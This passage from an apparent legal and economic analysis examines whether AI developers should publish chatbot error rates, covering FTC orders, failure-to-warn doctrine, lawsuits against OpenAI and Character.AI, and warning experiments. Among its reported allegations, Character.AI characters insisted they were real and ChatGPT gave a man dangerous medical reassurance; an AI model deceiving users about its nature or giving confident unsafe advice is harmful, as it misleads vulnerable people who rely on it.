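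The proposal would penalise some failures to disclose, but a developer could probably comply by disclosing that it adjusts answers, without measuring how many are wrong. The proposal met strong opposition before comments closed on 31 July. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Techdirt makes a similar objection in the title of *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026).

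### Whether a company that publishes no figure would comply

Workado could comply with its order by never mentioning accuracy again, because the order forbids unsupported claims but does not require supported ones. If it makes no claims, it has no evidence to preserve and no need to run a test. It could keep selling the same detector without telling new customers that it did well on abstracts but poorly on everything else.

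Pieces could also avoid its duty to explain its metrics by no longer publishing hallucination rates, but it would still have to disclose the limitations it knew about or reasonably should have known about. Applying each set of terms to the dose chatbot's developer, which found error rates of 2% for adults and 32% for children, makes the difference clearer.

| Statement | Under terms like Workado's | Under terms like Pieces's |
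|---|---|---|
| "Can make mistakes" | Allowed | Allowed only if the developer also discloses the problem with children's doses |
| "Wrong on 8% of 1,000 dose questions, mostly for children" | Allowed if the test was sound | Allowed if the developer also explains what it counted as wrong and how it ran the test |
| "98% accurate" | Forbidden, because it hides the children's results | Forbidden for the same reason |

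Neither set of terms would require the developer to publish the 32% figure. Under terms like Pieces's, it might be enough to disclose that the system is "less reliable for children's doses", which would still be informative.

The Workado order fits the hypothesis that the law favours vagueness, but the incentive is weaker for some developers than for others. A developer that has never tested its system can avoid the cost of testing by making no accuracy claim. Making a claim adds less of a burden for a developer that already has a sound test, because the FTC accepts internal tests and does not penalise developers for reporting unflattering figures. The developer must still keep the records and update the figure when the model changes.

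Both orders also make any figures the companies publish more useful. To advertise a percentage again, Workado needs a test that uses texts similar to its customers'. Pieces has to define "severe" or pay an auditor. A hospital comparing two suppliers could then see whether one had a lower rate only because it counted fewer errors as severe.

A general warning gives a developer little protection against this kind of enforcement. The FTC has long held that accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. The warning "can make mistakes" is also consistent with the claim "98% accurate", so a nurse who read both would still have no reason to distrust the children's doses. In Georgia, OpenAI's warnings helped show that it had been careful, but the FTC can show that an advertisement is deceptive without proving carelessness.

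A developer that avoids figures can still face enforcement. The Workado order covers implied claims, and the Texas attorney general objected to "highly accurate" as well as to the rates. A developer that markets a chatbot to children's hospitals arguably implies that the chatbot is fit to answer questions about children's doses. If the developer's own test showed otherwise, the FTC could call the marketing deceptive even if it contained no percentage.

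The FTC can also act against silence as an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In 1984, the FTC held that International Harvester had acted unfairly, though not deceptively, by failing to warn customers adequately that hot fuel could erupt from its tractors when the driver opened the fuel cap.

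A wrong dose for a child is a substantial injury, and publishing a test result costs little. The developer would answer that nurses could avoid the injury by checking every dose. The FTC could reply that the nurses bought the chatbot so that they would not have to check every dose themselves.

The current FTC may be reluctant to use this power. It cancelled the Rytr order partly because the complaint had not shown a likely injury. In the Workado case, it declined the Electronic Privacy Information Center's request to find the company's conduct unfair. None of these orders punished a company simply for not disclosing an error rate it had measured.

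## Product warnings: the duty to be specific and the pull towards warning of everything

An injured person can sue a manufacturer for failure to warn of a danger, even if everything the manufacturer published was true. A company cannot meet a duty to warn by keeping quiet, whereas Workado can comply with its order by making no accuracy claims.

### When a warning is adequate

Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) makes a commercial seller strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to its user. A flawlessly made product can be defective if it needed a warning and came without one. But the official comments limit the duty to warn to dangers the seller knew about or should have discovered with reasonable skill and foresight, which brings a failure-to-warn claim close to negligence.

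Section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, makes the test explicit. A product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and leaving them out makes it "not reasonably safe". Whether a warning is adequate depends on what it says, how prominent it is and who will read it. Neither Restatement binds courts, and states differ in how much of each they follow.

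The claimant must also prove causation, meaning that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. This is hard to prove because it depends on how someone would have responded to a warning that was not given. Some states make this easier with a "heeding presumption", under which the court assumes that the claimant would have followed an adequate warning unless the defendant shows otherwise. California, where several of the suits against OpenAI are pending, has not adopted it.

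In the hospital example, the developer could hardly deny that wrong children's doses were foreseeable, since its own test found 32% of them wrong. The warning "Can make mistakes" does not mention children, so a court would probably find it inadequate. "Often wrong on children's doses: check every one" would probably be adequate, even without a figure. The duty therefore gives a developer more reason to say what the chatbot gets wrong than to publish the error rate. The rate matters mainly to a ward deciding whether to use the chatbot for children at all.

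The developer would gain less from not testing than it would in a defamation case that depends on what it actually knew. If a reasonable company would have tested children's doses before selling to hospitals, the parents can argue that the developer should have known.

### Why makers add warnings

*Wyeth v. Levine* (US Supreme Court, 2009) shows how much detail a jury may expect in a warning. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinician tried to inject the anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into a vein and it entered an artery. The label warned that this could cause gangrene. Levine argued that it should also have told clinicians to use a drip, which carried less risk. A Vermont jury agreed, and the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $6.7 million.

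A manufacturer that reads about that verdict will naturally add a sentence to its label, because printing it costs almost nothing and leaving it out could cost millions. Hardly anyone sues over a surplus warning. The jury in a later case will hear from a patient injured after a warning was left out, but not from the patients whose doctors missed something important because the label was too long.

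In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products*, a 1988 case about gas cylinders, a federal appeals court rejected a demand for more detailed warnings. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item". The Third Restatement makes a similar point about warnings of obvious risks. However, a manufacturer cannot be sure that the judge in its own case will agree, so it still has reason to add another warning.

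Prescription drugs show where this can lead. In 2011 Jon Duke and colleagues used software to count the side effects listed on more than 5,600 US drug labels. The average label listed about 70, commonly prescribed drugs averaged around 100, and one label listed 525. Duke attributed much of this to manufacturers protecting themselves from lawsuits. The count alone can't prove that, because widely used drugs also generate more reports of side effects, and regulators require companies to list many of them.

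The rules for changing drug labels also favour longer ones. A manufacturer can often strengthen a warning before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the change, but it generally needs approval first to remove one. In 2006 the FDA responded to the length of labels by requiring newer ones to open with a half-page summary. Fear of lawsuits may explain why labels list so many side effects. Labels also report how often many of these occurred in trials, often beside the rate for a placebo, but they do so because FDA rules require those figures.

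The developer of the dose chatbot could respond to the same pressure by warning about children, older patients, pregnancy, kidney disease, drug interactions and recently approved drugs. Suppose these warnings covered 900 of the 1,000 test questions. Even if those 900 included all 80 errors, a nurse who checked every flagged answer would find a mistake about once in 11 checks. With a warning about children alone, she would find one about once in three checks. She would probably stop checking much sooner with the longer list.

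A general warning is more attractive for a chatbot than for a drug. Displaying "Often wrong on children's doses" beside the text box could cost the developer sales to children's hospitals, whereas adding another item to a help page costs nothing. The cheapest option is to show "can make mistakes" on the screen and put a long list of warnings on the help page. This is a weaker legal defence, because courts ask whether users were likely to see the warning they needed.

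### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability for a missing warning applies only to products. The most influential ruling on this requirement so far came in May 2025, in the Florida wrongful-death case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities.

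Judge Anne Conway noted that courts usually don't treat ideas and words as products, and that they had applied this rule to video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a case where a driver allegedly hit someone because the app had distracted him. Conway drew the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app".

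This distinction is a problem for anyone harmed by a wrong answer. A false dose looks like an expression within the app, much like the encyclopedia entry on the deadly mushroom. The parents in the hospital example would do better to argue that the app was defective because it displayed children's doses without flagging them. The missing warning, unlike the dose, is a feature of the app. (The European Union's new product liability rules avoid much of this argument by naming software as a product.)

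In her failure-to-warn claim, Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son from using the app if she had known about its inherent dangers. The defendants objected that she had not claimed to monitor his use of technology or to read the warnings that came with software. Conway agreed that a claimant who did not read an existing warning cannot prove causation, but she knew of no authority that required Garcia to describe a history of obeying warnings. She let the claim proceed.

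Character.AI had displayed a line reminding users that everything its characters said was made up, which is close to the fiction label that Volokh thinks could defeat a defamation claim. The disclaimer did not end this case, partly because the danger Garcia described was emotional attachment, which people can form to a character they know is invented. She also alleged that many of the characters, if asked, insisted they were real.

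Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that interim victories like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope", though he also considers the possibility that such suits could destroy the AI industry. The order, like the refusal to dismiss Starbuck's suit, is only weak evidence of who would have won. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a verdict on what warning would have been adequate.

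One part of the order may discourage research into risks. Garcia alleged that Google, which had worked with Character Technologies, knew of the dangers because its own employees had studied them. Conway held that this could support an inference that Google had actual knowledge, which aiding and abetting requires. A company that had commissioned no such studies would have been harder to sue for aiding and abetting, but no harder to sue for negligence.

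### The warnings that plaintiffs say were missing

Several families and users have since brought failure-to-warn claims against OpenAI, usually in both strict liability and negligence. The April 2026 complaint in *Doe v. OpenAI*, for example, includes a count of each. The negligence count can survive even if a judge decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They said the company should have warned about psychological dependency, harmful content, the limits of its safety features and special dangers to vulnerable minors.

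Zane Shamblin's parents also plead failure to warn. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, they allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing their son over to a human, but that no human was there and the conversation with the chatbot continued. If so, a short, specific notice that ChatGPT could not connect users to a person would have given him useful information that "can make mistakes" does not.

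The claim most closely related to reliability is that of Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor who sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he came to rely on ChatGPT for advice about dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, advised him to rest in a recliner, and told him not to consider his condition serious until he had had at least eight to ten more episodes. On 13 July 2025, he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, hours after ChatGPT had described a tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". His doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots.

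The complaint dismisses the line "can make mistakes. Check important info" as a "small, meager label". It lists four warnings that a careful company would have given:

- clear restrictions on using the model for medical advice
- prominent disclosure of its inaccuracies in giving such advice
- prominent disclosure of the risks of following incorrect advice
- explicit warnings against using it in place of a professional

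Three of the four are still quite general. OpenAI could provide them by writing that ChatGPT is not for medical use, that wrong advice can cause injury and that users should see a doctor. The fourth, disclosure of the model's inaccuracies, might require a test result, but "often wrong about symptoms" could also be enough. Winters does not argue that OpenAI should have published an error rate.

Elsewhere the complaint repeats the Raines' list almost item for item, with "vulnerable users" in place of minors, and adds the risk of incorrect or dangerous medical advice. It also keeps an argument about users having delusions in a mental health crisis, although that has little to do with the blood clots in this case. Lawyers reuse each other's work, but the effect on a defendant is that, as with drug labels, each new injury adds to the list of things the company should have mentioned.

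A more informative warning was possible in principle. According to the complaint, a 2026 study tested ChatGPT Health, a later OpenAI product, on 60 medical scenarios under 16 conditions and found that it missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. A user who knew that would have good reason to call a doctor about a worrying symptom. But the study came out after Winters's injury and tested a different product, so it does not show what OpenAI knew in 2025.

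Winters relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures to show what the company knew. *AI in Health Care*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that his complaint uses the model's system card, which acknowledged a risk of "emotional overreliance" before he was injured. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports a similar argument in another case, in which a family alleges that ChatGPT gave a man called Sam dosing recommendations before a fatal overdose, and that such tailored advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics".

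The weakness in OpenAI's position is that it acknowledged the specific danger in a document for specialists, while the user saw only a general warning. Putting the specific danger on the screen would address that weakness without hiding anything. A developer could instead publish less in its system cards, which would remove one easy way to prove what it knew, but the plaintiffs could still ask for its internal documents in discovery.

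OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). According to the complaint, ChatGPT answered a question in October 2024 about numbness in Winters's thigh and added that he should consult a healthcare provider. His family later urged him to get medical care. OpenAI can use this account to argue that Winters disregarded both and would have disregarded a longer label too.

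Winters has a good reply. The complaint alleges that the reminders became rarer as his conversations grew longer, which fits a wider decline in medical disclaimers that researchers have measured across chatbots. It also alleges that he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain he did not need a doctor. Someone who keeps asking that might well have acted on a clear warning in the answer.

### How people respond to warnings about AI

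In such a case, experiments can help show whether a general warning does any good and whether a better one would have changed what the user did.

In the trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the on-screen warning made almost no difference to medical students' diagnoses. The students gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who had not. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the warning made some students think harder without changing their decisions.

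A larger experiment, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), found more benefit from a general warning. Its 400 participants, recruited online, answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's model GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong, and participants earned a small bonus for correct answers.

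One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw words highlighted in pink or red if the model had assigned them a low probability, and a fourth saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The results below are for the logic questions and count only cases where the participant had first chosen a different answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
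|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a general reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 37% |

The general reminder was the only change that significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The highlighting made people more suspicious of wrong advice, but apparently of correct advice too. This counts against the view that general warnings are useless and specific ones work.

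The reminder's success on the logic questions is not strong evidence for general warnings, however. It was the only one of 12 such comparisons across the two tasks to reach statistical significance, and it did so only narrowly. On the jars task, nothing worked significantly better than plain advice. The participants also saw the reminder only a few times, whereas ChatGPT users have seen theirs for years, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning attached to every answer.

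The highlighting was also a poor specific warning. A language model may assign a low probability to a word because it could have phrased the sentence another way, even if the claim is true. Participants knew that red meant uncertain, but not how the researchers had measured uncertainty.

Uncertainty expressed in words has worked better. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Less personal phrases like "it's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and others in which people became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's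 measured confidence.

These phrases help only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. If the dose chatbot is as confident about wrong children's doses as about right ones, it will express no doubt about the wrong ones. A fixed warning based on the developer's test would still appear beside each of them.

Descriptions of where a system fails have the best results so far. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested such descriptions with 225 participants, who identified fake reviews and classified satellite images and birds. The descriptions helped people catch errors and also made them rely on the AI more where it was accurate. A general warning has no obvious way of increasing reliance only where the AI is accurate. But the systems in the experiment only classified reviews and images, so the finding may not apply to chatbots.

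Developers can also make answers easier to check. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how explanations and links to sources affect people's reliance on a chatbot's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. A developer might therefore prevent more injuries by linking to the hospital's dosing guide than by writing a better warning.

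A figure can mislead if it comes from the wrong test, as with Workado's 98%. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, some with the help of a chatbot. Tested alone, the chatbots identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than people using their usual resources. A patient who read "94.9% accurate" would expect much more help than these users got.

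### What the experiments mean for causation

Both sides in a lawsuit can use these findings. If general warnings rarely change what people do, plaintiffs can argue that a warning that a system "can make mistakes" was inadequate and that the developer should have known it. But defendants can argue that a different warning would not have prevented the injury either.

The logic questions give a rough idea of how hard causation could be to prove. A reminder cut the share of people who followed wrong advice from 56% to 44%, preventing about one in five of these errors. Highlighting prevented about one in three. Both figures are well below half, and a plaintiff normally has to show that a warning would more likely than not have prevented the harm.

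Those numbers can't be applied directly to Winters, who had had months of conversations and had much more to lose than a 26-cent bonus. A jury would consider what he in particular would have done, and a warning that ChatGPT often misses emergencies might have changed his behavior far more than a reminder to verify changed the behavior of people solving puzzles. But when the evidence is this uncertain, the burden of proof matters a great deal. In a state with a heeding presumption, OpenAI would have to show that he would have ignored a better warning, whereas in California Winters has to show that he would have followed it.

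## The choice to measure and publish an error rate

In the dose chatbot example, the developer already has the test results. A real developer first has to decide whether to run such a test, knowing that the results may be used in court, and then whether to publish them.

### Test results as evidence

Plaintiffs can demand internal test reports in discovery unless a legal privilege covers them, so an unpublished result can still end up in court. The parents in the hospital example could obtain the spreadsheet that records 64 wrong answers to 200 questions about children.

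The spreadsheet would show that a wrong children's dose was foreseeable. It would also prove that this developer knew of the danger, and a company that ignores a serious danger it knows about risks punitive damages. Finally, the spreadsheet would contradict the "98% accurate" claim.

Publishing an error rate mainly gives plaintiffs the result earlier. A judge can dismiss a suit before discovery has produced anything, as happened to GitLab's investors when they could not point to facts that contradicted the company's figures. A published error rate of 32% would give the parents a fact to put in their initial complaint.

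Adam Raine's parents have used OpenAI's own accuracy figure against it. Their *First Amended Complaint* cites OpenAI's documentation for its risk-scoring software, which is said to detect self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". The Raines use this figure, which a developer would normally publish to promote its software, to argue that OpenAI could recognise their son's crisis but never stopped a conversation. They also allege that the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm but gave the last image he uploaded a risk score of 0%. A lower published figure would have made it easier to argue that the software was defective, but harder to argue that the company must have known about the crisis.

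OpenAI published another figure in its GPT-5 system card on 7 August 2025. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*, GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, identified self-harm content in 100% of single-prompt tests but only 73.5% of tests with longer dialogues. This disclosure is informative because it would give a parent good reason to worry about long conversations. The Raines' lawyers cited it in a lawsuit the same month.

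The system card came out in August and Adam died in April, so the card does not prove what OpenAI knew while he was using ChatGPT. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the suit refers to a "critical defect" that became apparent only after the card came out. OpenAI could use that to argue that it had not known of the defect earlier, and the Raines could reply that it should have tested long conversations before the launch.

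Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused Adam's death and told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families who are still finding out whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

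### Testing as evidence of care

The Raines also accuse OpenAI of testing too little. They allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google event by a day, and that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. If a jury accepted this account, the missing tests would be evidence of carelessness.

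A developer that avoids testing also has less evidence to use in its own defence. Air Canada lost on negligence after giving the tribunal no evidence of how it had checked its chatbot. In *Walters*, OpenAI won on negligence partly because nobody rebutted its evidence that it had taken care.

Henderson and colleagues find that red teaming can raise or lower a developer's legal liability. If a developer finds harmful output and retrains the model to prevent it, this may create proof that the developer knew about that kind of harm. Retraining also shapes the model's answers, which may weaken any claim the developer has to Section 230 protection. But the same work may count as "reasonable care" in a negligence case.

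Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Henderson and colleagues think a broad version of this doctrine would weaken the incentive not to test, since every developer now knows that models generate some false statements, but they consider the question unresolved. A developer that simply never tested children's doses could argue that it took no deliberate step to avoid knowing.

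In a negligence case, much depends on what the developer does after the test. If it finds the 32% error rate and blocks questions about children, the test is good evidence of care. If the developer can't fix the problem but warns nurses, it still has a reasonable defence. Its position is worst if it finds the problem and keeps selling the chatbot unchanged, because the parents can then use the test as their best evidence.

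### Why buyers should treat silence as bad news

A developer also has to think about sales. Economists have argued that buyers can force a seller to disclose bad results even if the law does not require it.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would earn more by promising at least seven. If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number.

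The same reasoning applies to competing chatbots. Suppose four developers sell dose chatbots with error rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%, and each knows its own rate. If all four keep quiet, buyers assume the average, which is 20%. The two best developers gain by publishing. Buyers then assume an average of 32.5% for the other two, so the developer with 20% publishes too. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its error rate is higher than the others.

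In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman whose reports can be vague but never false. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything relevant. On this theory, a general warning such as "can make mistakes" should badly hurt sales. The warning is true of all four chatbots, so a sceptical buyer would assume the one on offer has the 45% error rate.

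Real buyers evidently do not react this way, and the theory's assumptions help explain why. Both economists assume that sellers cannot lie, which in practice requires laws against false claims, such as those the FTC enforces.

Grossman's buyers can also check a claim for free after the sale, by counting the apples or weighing a diamond. To check a claimed 5% error rate, a hospital would need a qualified person to mark hundreds of answers. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information, and Milgrom's buyers can even detect when the seller is withholding something. Finally, buyers have to reason through all the steps above. A hospital's purchasing department might do that, but someone asking a free chatbot about a rash almost certainly won't.

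Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data, so the seller can report just its most favourable results. The buyer assumes that the missing results are no better than the worst one reported, but does not learn how much worse they are. A developer with 40 test results and space for three in an advertisement can do the same.

Where quality is hard to check, Grossman thinks a warranty can take the place of disclosure. A lawyer who cannot prove their skill to a client can offer to charge $10,000 for winning and only $1,000 for losing. A buyer with a full warranty does not need to know the quality, and should be suspicious of a seller who offers less. OpenAI's liability cap is a weaker warning to its users than this logic suggests, because software companies so often limit their liability that a buyer learns little about a particular product from its cap. Grossman's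 basic warranty model also assumes that the buyer's behaviour does not affect the risk, whereas a nurse can prevent many accidents by checking.

### When a silent developer may simply not have tested

Buyers' suspicion is much less effective if they cannot tell whether a developer has run a test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that choose whether to find out how dangerous their products are.

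Suppose there are now eight dose chatbots, two at each of the four error rates, and only one developer in each pair has tested its system. The tested developers with rates of 5%, 10% and 20% still publish. The tested developer with a rate of 45% stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from the four that have not tested. These five have an average error rate of 25%, so buyers treat the worst chatbot as if its rate were 25%. Polinsky and Shavell write that such a firm can "ride on the coattails" of firms that do not know their own risk. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar effect when tests are sometimes inconclusive, where a seller with a bad result can stay silent and look like one with no clear result.

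A law that required developers to publish any test results they had would expose the worst chatbot, but it would also make testing less attractive. Suppose a developer that has not tested its chatbot thinks error rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% are equally likely. If disclosure is voluntary, it can test and publish any result except 45%, which it can hide so that buyers assume 25%. Buyers will then assume an error rate of 15% on average, ten percentage points lower than the 25% they assume if the developer does not test.

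If disclosure is compulsory, the developer has to admit to the 45%, so the average after testing rises to 20%. Buyers also stop being suspicious of silence, because only a developer that has not tested can stay silent. They assume 20% for that developer too, so the ten-point advantage disappears. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing keeps some value under a duty to disclose, since a firm that knows its risk can choose a better price, but it is always worth less than when disclosure is voluntary.

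Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers more of the information that firms already have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to gather more. Regulators could avoid this problem by also requiring tests, if they could specify the right ones, but that is hard to do. For example, Polinsky and Shavell note that US bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. A badly designed rule for medical chatbots might likewise require tests on adults' doses but not on children's.

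The result also depends on who pays for accidents. Under a negligence rule, Polinsky and Shavell expect firms to take enough care to avoid liability, so consumers bear the remaining losses and still need to know the risk. Their conclusions about disclosure are the same as with no liability. But they consider only negligence in making the product and leave out any duty to disclose its dangers, which the parents in the hospital example would most likely rely on.

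Strict liability, by contrast, can give the developer a reason to publish even bad results. If it had to pay for every injury except those that users could have prevented with reasonable precautions, publishing an error rate would save it money whenever that led a nurse to catch a wrong children's dose. This is one of the better arguments for applying strict liability to a chatbot's answers, though it assumes that courts compensate victims fully.

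### A simple model of the choice

The developer's choice can be written as a small calculation. The model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the developer has a favourable test result. Let G be what it gains if customers believe the published figure, and D the damages it would pay if it lost a lawsuit. Let q be its chance of losing a suit over the published figure, and r its chance of losing one despite using only a general warning. Publishing is worth G − qD on average, while staying vague costs rD. The developer therefore publishes if:

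G > (q − r)D

Suppose G is $4 million, D is $60 million, q is 10% and r is 2%. The expected damages are $6 million if the developer publishes and $1.2 million if it stays vague. Publishing adds $4.8 million in expected damages and gains $4 million in sales, so the developer stays vague. A modest change in either q or r would reverse the choice.

| Change | q | r | Extra legal cost of publishing | Developer's choice |
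|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | $4.8 million | Stay vague |
| Vagueness becomes riskier | 10% | 5% | $3 million | Publish |
| Publishing becomes safer | 5% | 2% | $1.8 million | Publish |

The developer's choice depends only on the difference between the risk of being vague and the risk of publishing. If both rose by five percentage points, the developer would pay more in damages but would still stay vague. The same applies to lawsuits such as those that eight state attorneys general separately announced against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They encourage developers to publish error rates only if they raise the risk of being vague by more than they raise the risk of publishing.

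The size of the damages also matters. If a contract capped them at $30 million, the extra legal cost of publishing would fall to $2.4 million and the developer would publish. But if being vague were already riskier than publishing, a cap would weaken the incentive to publish.

Bad results are a harder case because publishing them may reduce sales. Suppose publishing the 32% error rate would cost the developer $2 million in cancelled orders. Even if the law made published figures completely safe, so that q was zero, publishing would save the developer only $1.2 million in expected damages, so it would stay vague. It would publish only if r rose above about 3.3%. Protecting published figures may therefore be enough to get developers to publish good results but not bad ones.

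Now suppose the developer has not yet tested and expects a favourable result. Suppose also that it would face a higher risk if it tested and hid the result than if it never tested, because plaintiffs could find the result in discovery. Let r be 2% if it never tests and 5% if it hides a result, and keep the other numbers at their original values. Hiding the result costs $3 million on average. Publishing it costs $2 million, the $6 million in expected damages minus the $4 million gain. Never testing costs $1.2 million, so the developer does best not to test, even though it would publish a result if it had one.

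Courts could change this by ruling that a reasonable developer would have tested. If that raised r to 5% for untested developers too, not testing would cost $3 million, and the developer would do best to test and publish as long as the test cost less than $1 million. But punishing only developers that hide results could discourage testing.

### What the model leaves out

Testing a narrow product may cost little. At five minutes per answer, a pharmacist could mark the answers to all 1,000 dose questions in about 83 hours, for far less than $1 million. Testing a general chatbot is much harder, because people use it for thousands of different tasks and each one might need its own test.

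The model also leaves out accidents that informed users avoid. If nurses who knew about the children's doses caught enough errors to halve the developer's chance of losing a lawsuit, q would fall from 10% to 5%, and publishing would be worthwhile. Experiments on warnings have had mixed results, so it is uncertain whether nurses would check that carefully.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a professional who decides whether to use an AI system and whether to check its output, and a developer who decides how much to spend on accuracy. The professional cannot see how much the developer has spent. Making the professional liable for harm to others encourages checking, and making the developer liable encourages accuracy. The paper finds that professional liability is better only when checking is critical, and that it may stop being better as the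 technology improves.

They contrast this with an earlier model by Hay and Spier, in which users can see how much a manufacturer has invested in safety. In that model, making the users liable is enough, provided they can afford to pay. A credible error rate would bring chatbots closer to that situation, though it would reveal the result of the investment rather than the amount. A developer that published one could therefore argue that the hospital should bear more of the responsibility, which might lower the damages the developer expected to pay.

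Concern for its reputation could lead the developer either to publish an error rate or to withhold it. If it lost a lawsuit over a false figure, the loss of customers might hurt it more than the damages, but it might also lose customers if they learned that it had hidden a bad result. De Chiara and colleagues also show that professionals who fear for their own reputations may avoid an AI system even when the developer would pay for the system's mistakes. A published error rate might reassure some of those professionals, which would increase G.

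Insurance would reduce the share of damages that the developer pays, so sales would matter more in its decision whether to publish an error rate. But the insurer might demand test results before agreeing to cover the chatbot, or it might prefer that the developer make no accuracy claims.

Figures also go out of date, so the risk of publishing one can grow. Suppose q is 5% at publication and rises by three percentage points each time the developer replaces the model without repeating the test. With the original values for G, D and r, publishing stops being worthwhile once q passes about 8.7%. The first replacement would take q to 8% and the second to 11%, so the developer would have to repeat the test or withdraw the figure before the second.

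## What AI developers say about reliability in practice

If stating an error rate is legally riskier than giving a general warning, developers can be expected to avoid giving customers error rates. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft largely leave them out of their product interfaces and terms of use. But some of them publish many figures elsewhere, which the legal-risk hypothesis also has to explain.

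### On the screen and in the terms

All four companies warn users on screen that their chatbots can make mistakes, and most also tell them to check the answers. None of the warnings gives an error rate or mentions a specific subject.

The terms of use are longer and slightly more specific. In terms that took effect on 1 January 2026, OpenAI bars individual users from basing medical or other important decisions about a person on output relating to that person. A nurse who used an ordinary ChatGPT account to decide a child's dose would probably break the contract, even if the answer was accurate.

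Users who accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) acknowledge that outputs may be wrong "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity". The warning corrects a mistake people do make, since a dose given to the nearest tenth of a milligram looks more trustworthy than a rough one. It comes closer to informative disclosure than most of the other companies' terms, though it doesn't help a nurse tell which precise answers to distrust.

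On its help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, Google advises users to double-check responses about people and not to rely on its chatbot Gemini for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. Google repeats the warning about professional advice in its terms for generative AI.

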